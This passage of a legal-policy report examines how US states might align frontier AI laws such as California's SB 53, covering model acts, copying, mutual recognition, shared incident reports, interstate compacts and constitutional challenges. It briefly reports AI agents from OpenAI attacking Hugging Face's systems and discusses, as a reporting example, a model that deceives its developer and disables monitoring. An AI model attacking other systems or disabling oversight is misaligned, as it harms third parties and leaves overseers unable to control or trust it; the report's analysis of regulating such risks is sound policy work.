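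Regulators disagree about whether a bulletin is enough. In September 2025 Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, told colleagues that a model law would be premature, while Colorado's, Michael Conway, wanted to act before other state or federal bodies stepped in. The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) also describe a rival model act from an association of insurance legislators. It would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny a claim. Four insurance trade groups opposed it and the American Medical Association supported it. An obligation that strict needs a statute, so its supporters would have to persuade each legislature.

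The commissioners have been testing a common set of questions for examining insurers' AI. They planned to consider adopting it in autumn 2026, and that September they expanded the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. A shared questionnaire may do as much as a shared statute to make the rules similar in practice, because insurers prepare for the questions they expect.

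### Copying the first state

A state that copies another's statute can skip the drafting. New York's Governor Hochul settled on a text close to California's SB 53 less than three months after Governor Newsom signed it, and Illinois's governor signed a version about nine months after Newsom did. Copying is the only method that has produced binding rules for frontier AI in more than one state.

| Method | Who drafts | Who must agree | Speed | What keeps the texts alike |
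|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | Commissioners whom the states appoint | At least 20 state delegations, then each legislature | At least four years before states can enact it | Official comments and joint amendments, which states may ignore |
| Model bill | An interest group or company | Each legislature | Potentially one session | Continued lobbying |
| Legislators' network | Members and their staff | Each legislature | Potentially one session | Members' continued contact |
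| Regulators' bulletin | A committee of regulators | The association, then each regulator | About a year to draft; 20 states within 13 months | Shared guidance and examination tools |
| Copying | The first state's legislature | Each copying legislature | Three to nine months for SB 53 | Nothing, unless states keep copying amendments |

Copying also spreads mistakes. Illinois, for example, took an undefined term from New York's registration rule, an error that several years of line-by-line debate would probably have caught. Illinois and New York also took California's narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights. Such debate might not have changed that rule, which some companies may have wanted.

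Other states then start from the compromise reached in the first state. California's legislature held public hearings on SB 53, but New Yorkers and Illinoisans couldn't vote for the legislators who settled its terms. Their own legislatures could change the text, as Illinois did by adding audits, though each change makes the laws less alike. If other states copy the text without reopening the debate, lobbyists need to persuade only one legislature.

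### How identical laws drift apart

Two states can enact the same sentence and still have different law, because each state's highest court decides what its own statutes mean. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report a model's deception only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A California court might require evidence that the model could have caused a catastrophe, while an Illinois court interpreting the same words might find it sufficient that the model had disabled some of the developer's monitoring. The developer would then have to report the same event in Illinois but not in California.

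Uniform acts usually contain a clause telling courts to consider the need for uniformity, and official comments explain what the drafters meant. Both can help keep courts from interpreting the same text differently, though courts don't have to follow either. When a legislature copies another state's law, courts often presume that it also accepted the earlier decisions of that state's courts. That presumption offers little help with SB 53, which was too new to have a body of decisions when New York and Illinois copied it.

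Amendments will probably make the states' frontier AI laws diverge before court rulings do. New York's legislature, for example, could try to prevent this by adopting California's definitions "as amended from time to time", so that any change California made to them would automatically apply in New York. But this would let California's legislators change New York's law, and some state constitutions limit such delegation.

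### Which method suits AI?

A method that takes four years is badly suited to rules that depend on what models can currently do. Drafters who began a four-year project in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have finished their act in September 2026. They could have revised the text along the way, but they would have spent much of that time debating a technology that had already changed.

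Some rules, however, could last for decades, such as a ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers, or a requirement that auditors be independent. The Commission could reasonably draft uniform text on these subjects, where its slowness would matter less. The American Law Institute is already working on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and held a meeting on it in June 2026. Courts could use such principles to decide who pays for harm caused by an AI system, without waiting for a legislature.

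Computation thresholds, categories of reportable incident and testing methods will need changes much more often. The insurance model seems the most promising for these. Legislatures would enact the lasting duties and let agencies revise the technical details together, within statutory limits. The insurance bulletin spread quickly partly because states already had similar laws for it to interpret. California, New York and Illinois now also have similar frontier AI laws.

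The states don't yet have the institutions for their regulators to write shared rules. New York's AI office can write rules, but no California agency can revise SB 53's definitions, and no association brings the states' frontier AI regulators together. Legislators would also have to accept less direct control, and companies might find it easier to influence a few specialised officials than three legislatures. Publishing drafts for comment, as the insurance commissioners did, would reduce that risk, as would automatic expiry dates that force the legislatures to review what their agencies have done.

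Three agencies should find it easier to agree than fifty insurance commissioners. But California would have to take part, and its insurance department has kept its own AI guidance instead of adopting the common version.

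## Can states share one report, one audit or one investigation?

States with different laws can spare companies some duplicate work through mutual recognition, which means accepting what a company has done to comply with another state's law. For example, someone with a California driving licence can drive through Ohio without taking Ohio's test. None of the three frontier AI laws accepts another state's filing, so a developer that has reported an incident to New York must still report it to California and Illinois. But all three laws let a developer comply with some duties by following a federal standard instead.

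### Accepting a federal standard

SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's rules or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. It is then treated as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and it violates California law if it fails to meet that standard.

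This gives the state some power to enforce federal guidance, which is often voluntary. If a large developer chose to follow that guidance in place of California's rules and then ignored it, the attorney general could seek penalties.

New York and Illinois have similar clauses, with some important differences. The entries below come from Counsel Stack's text, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

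| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a standard? | No | No | Yes, if one qualifies |
| What the federal standard must include | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, measures against catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Any matching duty in the act |
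| Must the developer copy federal reports to the state? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

California could therefore accept a federal system and then no longer receive incident reports. A federal agency might choose to share the reports, but SB 53 gives the state no right to them. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies, which adds almost no work for them.

Congress has not enacted a reporting standard for frontier models, so these clauses have had little effect. Illinois's clause would be the hardest to satisfy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires a qualifying federal regime to include outside audits.

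### What OpenAI asked California to accept

OpenAI wanted a much broader clause. In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Its main example was the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A safety agreement with a federal agency would also have counted. OpenAI already worked with one such agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks.

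Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also argued that CAISI and the EU could support reviews that a state couldn't do, including tests that need sensitive information. He is probably right about the tests, because California's emergency office has no obvious way to judge whether a model's answers about a pathogen would help someone build a weapon.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, replied that Lehane was asking for substitution and calling it harmonisation. The critic defines harmonisation as governments aligning their definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each can still enforce its own law. Under substitution, a company that complies with one framework is excused from the other. The critic added that agreements with CAISI are voluntary and cover particular tests, that California can't enforce them, and that the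 test results may be secret.

This objection is strong for CAISI agreements, because letting an agency test a model does not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from misleading the public. It is weaker for the EU code, which has the same core duties as the state laws. But Lehane's proposal would have rewarded a company for signing the code, whether or not it complied.

SB 53 gave OpenAI only a small part of this. It accepts federal standards but not European ones, and only for incident reporting.

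A year later, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said SB 53 should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation and to have stronger cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these measures could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't easily afford them, though he thought they might also be necessary. New duties like these would make recognition harder, because another government's standard couldn't replace them until it included them too.

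### A bill that would have accepted other states' laws

Illinois considered the closest thing to mutual recognition in early 2026. SB 3444, the bill that would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, would also have treated a developer as complying with the Illinois act if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. The bill would have accepted the EU's requirements and certain federal agreements too, much as Lehane had proposed in California.

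Under the clause, a developer that followed SB 53 could have argued that it had also complied with the Illinois act and so deserved protection from liability in Illinois, even though California gives no such protection. The bill named no agency to judge which states' laws were similar enough, so the courts would have had to decide.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The dispute was mostly about liability, so it is weak evidence of whether either company would accept recognition on its own. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no clause on other states' laws.

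### Approved auditors

Independent verification organisations could also save work if several states accepted the same ones. But WilmerHale counts three states with laws on these organisations, California, Connecticut and Virginia, and their laws do very different things.

Virginia hasn't approved any auditors. The original bill would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *Va. Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether such a system would be feasible. The study's report is due November 1, 2026, according to BillTrack50, whose summary of the licensing proposal lists other states' methods of assessing AI among the subjects to consider.

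Connecticut has a pilot programme. Fathom, a group that promotes this model, says the programme is voluntary and that the legislature passed it in House Bill 5222. An analysis of another bill, SB 5, describes a similar provision (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). It would let the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five organisations to check compliance with the state's own laws on AI and data privacy.

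California's SB 813 is therefore the only one of the three to set up a full certification system, so Newsom had some basis for calling it the first in the nation.

Approval in one of these states has no automatic effect in another. Connecticut can choose the organisations in its pilot, but it can't qualify them to work under Illinois's law. Illinois doesn't license auditors. Its act requires them to be independent and to have demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety. A California certificate would be useful evidence of competence in Illinois, but a developer could hire an auditor without one.

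New York might be less open. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require yearly outside verification of large frontier developers. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier with no financial stake in it. After that, only verifiers accredited by New York would count, with no exception for those approved by another state. The bill has not become law.

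### Could an Illinois audit serve other states?

California and New York could benefit from Illinois's audits without changing their own laws, because developers will have to publish redacted copies of the audit reports. If an Illinois auditor finds that a company ignored its own risk thresholds, California's attorney general would have good reason to investigate. But the auditor reports on compliance with Illinois's act, so the finding wouldn't by itself prove a violation of SB 53.

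Other states may not be able to get much more than the redacted report. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that Illinois agencies don't have to release unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers under the state's public records law.

If New York passed Gounardes's bill, an Illinois report wouldn't satisfy it. The auditor would also have to report where a developer's framework was too vague to check, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements conflicted with the auditor's findings. New York officials could also read the full report. Most of the work would still overlap, so a developer could hire one firm to inspect its records once and write two reports. From 2029 that firm would need New York's accreditation, which would probably meet Illinois's requirements too, so New York would in effect decide who could audit for both states.

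### Interstate compacts

States could make this kind of sharing binding through an interstate compact. Each state passes a statute with the same terms, and those terms become a contract between the members. No member can change the terms alone, although most compacts let a state leave. No compact on frontier AI exists, but states have used compacts for taxes, insurance and professional licences.

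The Constitution forbids states to make any "Agreement or Compact" with each other without Congress's consent. Read literally, this would cover even a shared reporting form. But in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a state border, the Supreme Court said states need consent only for agreements that tend to increase their political power at the expense of federal supremacy.

The Court applied that test in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Several states had signed a compact creating a commission to coordinate how they taxed multistate companies, and Congress had never approved it. The Court upheld the compact because it gave the states no powers they lacked on their own. Each state could also reject the commission's rules and leave whenever it liked.

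The tax commission is a useful precedent for AI because its staff can audit a company once for several states, and each state then decides how much tax the company owes. A frontier AI commission could inspect a developer's records once and let California, New York and Illinois each decide whether the findings showed a violation. This arrangement probably wouldn't need Congress's consent. A commission would have a much weaker case for operating without that consent if it could order a developer to stop training a model and member states couldn't reject the order.

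Congress's consent to a compact would have advantages even where the Constitution doesn't require it, because consent turns the compact into federal law. But a Congress that hasn't agreed on its own frontier AI rules may not be willing to approve the states' rules.

The compact on insurance products shows how states can share decisions and keep some independence. An insurer can file a life insurance, annuity, disability or long-term care product with one commission and, after approval, sell it in all the member states. The commission adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state can opt out of a standard by passing a statute, or by issuing a regulation after finding that the standard doesn't reasonably protect its residents. Insurers must then follow that state's own rules.

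Opt-outs make it easier for states to join, but each one makes a single filing less useful. They also don't prevent every conflict with state law. Colorado's law let life insurers refuse to pay for a suicide only in a policy's first year, while the commission's standard let them refuse for the first two. In *Amica Life Insurance v. Wertz* (2020), Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature couldn't give an interstate commission the power to override a state statute in this way. An AI compact could fail in one state for the same reason, even if the US Constitution allowed it.

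Membership would be another difficulty, because an AI compact would have little to coordinate without California and New York. As of 2025, neither had joined the insurance compact, which has more than 40 member states.

### Joint investigations

Attorneys general can work together without a compact or matching AI laws because almost every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices. They can question a company together, share documents under a confidentiality agreement, and then each sue or settle under their own state's law.

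California and Delaware have already done something similar with a frontier developer, OpenAI, which wanted to restructure its for-profit business in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority over OpenAI's charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there, so neither needed an AI statute to seek conditions on the restructuring. In September they wrote to the company together about the safety of young users. In October both agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted their conditions, one of which requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

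Privacy regulators have made cooperation more routine. In April 2025 California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states, including California, formed a Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That September, officials in California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly looking for companies that ignored browser settings visitors use to opt out of the sale of their data. In November, California, Connecticut and New York reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach of students' data.

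Joint letters are more common and take much less work. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned leading AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harming children. In January 2026, 35 wrote to xAI about sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent. A letter doesn't bind the company that receives it, but the company will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

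The attack on Hugging Face would have suited a joint investigation because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, giving both states an interest. Bonta sued on behalf of California alone. New York's attorney general could still investigate under the state's consumer protection laws, but the two offices might ask for the same documents twice and then seek different changes to how OpenAI works.

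Joint investigations are a limited way to align state rules. They usually start after something has gone wrong. They can lead to common terms for one developer fairly quickly, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and its competitors may not follow the same terms.

### One incident form for three states

A shared incident form would be easier to arrange than a shared audit or a compact. California, New York and Illinois each require their agency to set up a reporting system that records the same four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

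The agencies could agree on one form and one website that would send each report to all the offices entitled to it: California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's AI office, and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers would file within 72 hours, which would also meet California's longer deadline. This probably needs no new legislation, because each agency can design its own form and developers would still legally be filing in every state.

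The form would help the states and the public more than developers, who would save only a few hours per incident. California's first summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The same incident could appear in all three, and because the summaries will be anonymous, readers might count it three times. A shared reference number would prevent this.

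A more ambitious version would let a developer report to one state and satisfy all three. The legislatures would have to change several rules:

| Subject | Rule now | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the report | Each state accepts only federal alternatives | Accept a report made to either of the other two states |
| Passing it on | New York may send reports to "other governmental entities"; California and Illinois may send them to "appropriate state agencies", which probably means their own | Require each state to forward reports immediately |
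| Confidentiality | California protects reports that developers submit under SB 53, which may not cover a copy from New York | Protect forwarded copies too |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 72 hours in all three, counted from when the developer has a reasonable belief |
| Penalties | Each state penalises a large developer that doesn't report to it | Make a late or missing shared report a violation in every state whose law covers the incident |

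Suppose a developer reports to New York that a model has deceived it, and New York's office forwards the report to California and Illinois the same day. The developer has written only one report, and all three states keep their power to enforce the law. California and Illinois can each ask their own questions and bring their own case.

This arrangement could run into legal and security problems. New York's law doesn't cover a model with no connection to the state. If a developer reported an incident involving an unreleased model in California to New York's office, New York's confidentiality rules might not protect the report, so the developer would have to file in California instead. A single website holding descriptions of failures at every major developer would also be an attractive target for hackers.

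The most likely threat to shared reporting is a change in one state's law. California's AB 1 would cut the ordinary deadline to 24 hours and make developers report more kinds of incident. New York and Illinois could accept the faster reports, but California could no longer rely on reports that met only the other states' rules. The states could keep the shared form by adding a section for California, but they could keep the agreement to accept one state's report in all three only if New York and Illinois changed their laws too.

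### Would companies choose the weakest state?

Mutual recognition can let companies choose the most lenient law available. If New York accepted any report that met California's current rules, a developer could take 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. If Illinois accepted compliance with California's law as a whole, developers could skip the audit Illinois requires. A state that wanted to attract AI companies could pass a very mild law that they could use to satisfy other states' requirements, much as Delaware attracted company registrations. SB 3444 would have allowed this because it would have accepted a "substantially similar" law from any state, including future laws.

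The federal clauses have a better safeguard because they accept only standards that are substantially equivalent or stricter. If states applied the same test to each other, California could accept New York's 72-hour reports, but New York wouldn't have to accept a report that took 15 days. This protects the stricter state, although someone still has to define "substantially", and companies will push for a loose definition.

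States can also agree on minimum standards before they recognise one another's decisions. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse with a multistate licence from one member state can work in all the others. Since 2018, the compact has required every member to apply the same minimum standards for that licence, including a criminal background check. As of 2025, California, New York and Illinois had all stayed out, so common standards aren't enough for every state to trust the others' decisions.

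The more states agree to accept from one another, the more a lenient state can weaken the rules. A shared form carries little risk because every state gets the same facts. Sharing auditors is riskier because developers might look for auditors from the state with the easiest accreditation. Accepting another state's whole safety law is the riskiest, and it would save large developers little because they can already publish one framework that satisfies all three states.

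## Does the Constitution let one state regulate companies nationwide?

Read literally, SB 53 covers a company that does all its work in Texas. The Commerce Clause limits how far a state can burden or control business elsewhere, and the First Amendment limits what it can force a company to say. No court has ruled on how either applies to SB 53 or to the New York and Illinois frontier AI laws. The closest cases are a Supreme Court decision about pork and two lawsuits by xAI.

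### Three limits on state power

The Supreme Court has long inferred that Congress's power over interstate commerce also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, divides the doctrine into three branches in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion hosted by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

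The least controversial branch bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. New Jersey couldn't close its landfills to waste from other states, and Hawaii couldn't limit a tax break to liquor made from Hawaiian crops.

Under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, the Court struck down Arizona's order that a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have meant building a $200,000 packing plant there. Iowa lost under this kind of test after it banned 65-foot double trailers that neighbouring states allowed. Trucking companies had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks, and the Court didn't believe that the ban made roads safer.

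The third branch concerns laws that control conduct outside the state. Connecticut, for example, once required beer suppliers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. The Court struck that law down in 1989, partly because it controlled prices elsewhere. How much of this branch still applies is disputed.

### The pork case

In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California eats about 13% of the country's pork and imports almost all of it, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Pork producers sued, estimating that compliance would raise farm production costs by 9.2%. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

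The producers conceded that Proposition 12 didn't discriminate, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many, perhaps most, state laws affect behaviour in other states. State income taxes, for instance, lead some people to move. He read the older cases on prices as cases about protectionism.

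The justices split over *Pike*:

| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider |

Six justices thought courts could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. Only four held both views, so California won without a majority agreeing on why.

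Four justices reasoned that the law didn't substantially burden interstate commerce because the producers could change their methods, separate the pork bound for California, or stop selling there. Five justices disagreed, but Mezzina says the four justices' view may still bind lower courts under the rules for interpreting divided decisions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court does any balancing. That seems too strong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote California needed, wrote that a *Pike* claim doesn't fail just because the challenger hasn't alleged discrimination. The paper is more convincing when it notes that the justices didn't say what happens when two states impose conflicting requirements.

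The decision also gave large states some protection. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that California's market was too valuable for most producers to leave, so the state was in effect regulating pig farms everywhere. Gorsuch replied that by this reasoning, voters in small states would have more power to regulate sales than voters in large ones. If Kavanaugh's view had prevailed, a strong California effect would have been evidence that a California law was unconstitutional.

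### Does SB 53 burden commerce too much?

SB 53 would almost certainly survive a discrimination claim. It applies the same thresholds to every developer, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian.

New York's law mostly burdens companies based elsewhere, but that alone doesn't make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers and so the burden fell entirely on outsiders. A challenger would have a better case if New York had exempted a local competitor.

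Challengers have a stronger case under the balancing test. Their best argument against state rules on frontier models is that a developer can't cheaply make one model for each state. As a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation puts it, building new pig pens is feasible, but training a second frontier model is "a billion dollar undertaking". A state rule that changed how a developer trains its model would therefore change the model for users everywhere else. The cost of training separate models both helps California's rules spread and exposes them to legal challenge.

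But SB 53 doesn't tell companies how to train models. A developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country, and most of its other duties involve reporting. Amendments also lightened the burden. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made summaries of internal-use risks confidential.

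California would say the local benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe that kills or injures its residents. A challenger could call that benefit speculative, as the Court did with Iowa's safety claims. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that the interstate costs of some state AI proposals substantially outweigh their local benefits. The Hugging Face attack gives California better evidence of danger than it had when SB 53 passed, but the state would still have to explain how the law's specific duties reduce that danger.

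Even so, the burden must be *clearly* excessive. A reporting law that costs large developers little can survive with modest evidence of benefit.

State rules on chatbots are easier to defend than rules on model training because companies can vary a chatbot by state. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes how the law has changed with the technology. An early federal ruling struck down a New York internet law because publishers couldn't tell which state a reader was in. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law against a First Amendment challenge, websites could locate users and adjust their services. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether websites can feasibly locate users. This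 reasoning helps a state defend an age check, but it would do little to support a rule on how to train a model that everyone shares.

### Does it regulate conduct in other states?

Proposition 12 regulated sales inside California. Mezzina contrasts this with a hypothetical law that made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely in Iowa if their pork later reached California. The farmer might have to do the same thing under both laws, but the second would directly regulate farming in Iowa. He thinks that law would still raise serious constitutional questions after *Ross*.

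SB 53 looks more like the second law. It imposes duties on anyone who trains a large enough model, and its text doesn't limit those duties to models that Californians use. New York's act is easier to defend because it excludes models with no connection to the state.

Suppose a developer in Texas trains a model, uses it only in its own Texas offices, and sells a different model to Californians. SB 53's text would require the developer to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal model. The developer could argue that California has no authority over dealings between a Texas company and its Texas staff. It might also rely on the Due Process Clause, which limits a state's power to punish conduct that has no real connection to that state.

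The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that no state may project its laws into another, even if it believes it is helping the whole country, and that a state's policy experiment loses its constitutional protection once it includes people in other states. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo from an industry group, cites a court ruling since *Ross* that states still can't control the price of sales made wholly outside their borders, whether or not the law discriminates against interstate commerce. The memo concedes that the law is less clear on state regulation of other out-of-state conduct.

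California's best reply is that a dangerous model can harm Californians wherever its developer keeps it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents from a San Francisco company got into the systems of a company based in New York. A state can sometimes punish conduct outside its borders if the conduct was intended to cause harm within the state and did. But an unreleased model in Texas that has harmed nobody is a weaker basis for regulation than an actual attack.

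A court might avoid the question by interpreting the law narrowly. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the panel, points out that courts can read a broadly worded law as covering only products used or sold in the state. California's courts already presume that state laws don't apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly meant them to. Under that reading, SB 53 would cover the Texas company's public model but perhaps not its internal one.

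Developers that publish their model weights can't avoid California by declining to do business there, because they can't stop someone in the state from running a copy. Chief Justice John Roberts thought Proposition 12 was especially burdensome because it would force changes even on farmers who didn't want to sell to California. An open-weight developer could make a similar argument.

California could remove much of this risk by rewriting SB 53 as a condition on offering a frontier model to Californians. A Texas developer would then have to publish its framework before serving California, much as an Iowa farmer has to meet Proposition 12's standards before selling pork there. But the law would no longer cover models that companies never release, which may be among the most dangerous.

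### Can a state compel a developer to disclose risks?

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. But courts usually allow states to require simple factual disclosures about a product. The main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission.

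Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. The original purpose was to prevent deception, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also accepts others, such as public health. Other disclosure requirements face stricter review. At the strictest level, the state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

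California has lost two important cases on the limits of that category. A 2022 law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that those parts of the law were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to express opinions on contentious political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. The court also blocked a requirement that online companies report on how their services might harm children, because the reports made companies give opinions about harmful content.

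A challenger would compare SB 53 to those laws. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would still have to publish its approach to managing it. California would answer that the law requires a company to describe what it does with its own product, not to endorse the state's opinion. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a pathogen, the result is a fact, like the result of a crash test.

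Some of SB 53's duties are probably at greater legal risk than others. The requirement to disclose a model's release date and supported languages is easy to defend under *Zauderer*. Incident reports are also mostly factual, and the state keeps them confidential. The requirement to summarize catastrophic risks is the most vulnerable because it can call for a judgment about an event that has never happened. A court could strike down that requirement and leave the others in force.

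### xAI's case against California

xAI has already challenged another California disclosure law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that an illustrator could use a summary to learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

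xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, but none under the Commerce Clause. Besides objecting to compelled speech, xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block the law in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he let the case continue because California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, but found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he held only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, not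 that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a free-speech organisation also sided with the state, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, Popular AI reported.

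A First Amendment win for xAI would make SB 53 harder to defend, because a dataset's source is more plainly a fact than a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. A win for California would help SB 53 less than a loss would hurt it. The judges could simply agree that xAI offered too little evidence, and even a broad ruling on training data might not cover risk assessments. Their decision also won't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

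### xAI's case against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, this time including a Commerce Clause claim. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarises xAI's argument that the act reached any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built or used it. xAI also said it might have to retrain models nationwide, a burden it called clearly excessive under *Pike*. Its other claims were that the act compelled speech, was too vague, and violated the guarantee of equal protection.

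The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, after President Trump ordered it to set up a task force against state AI laws. It brought its own claim that the act violated equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which it said would push them to discriminate by race and sex. It also objected to an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity.

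*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) points out that the Department's complaint doesn't mention effects on interstate commerce. The Department joined under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it enter equal protection cases. That may explain why it raised nothing else, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean it thought xAI's Commerce Clause claim was weak. Either way, its involvement has little bearing on SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination.

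Enforcement stopped before the court considered any of these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that all three parties asked for a pause because legislators might change the act. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Colorado from penalising violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction. xAI would have 28 days to revise its case after the state issued final rules or replaced the act.

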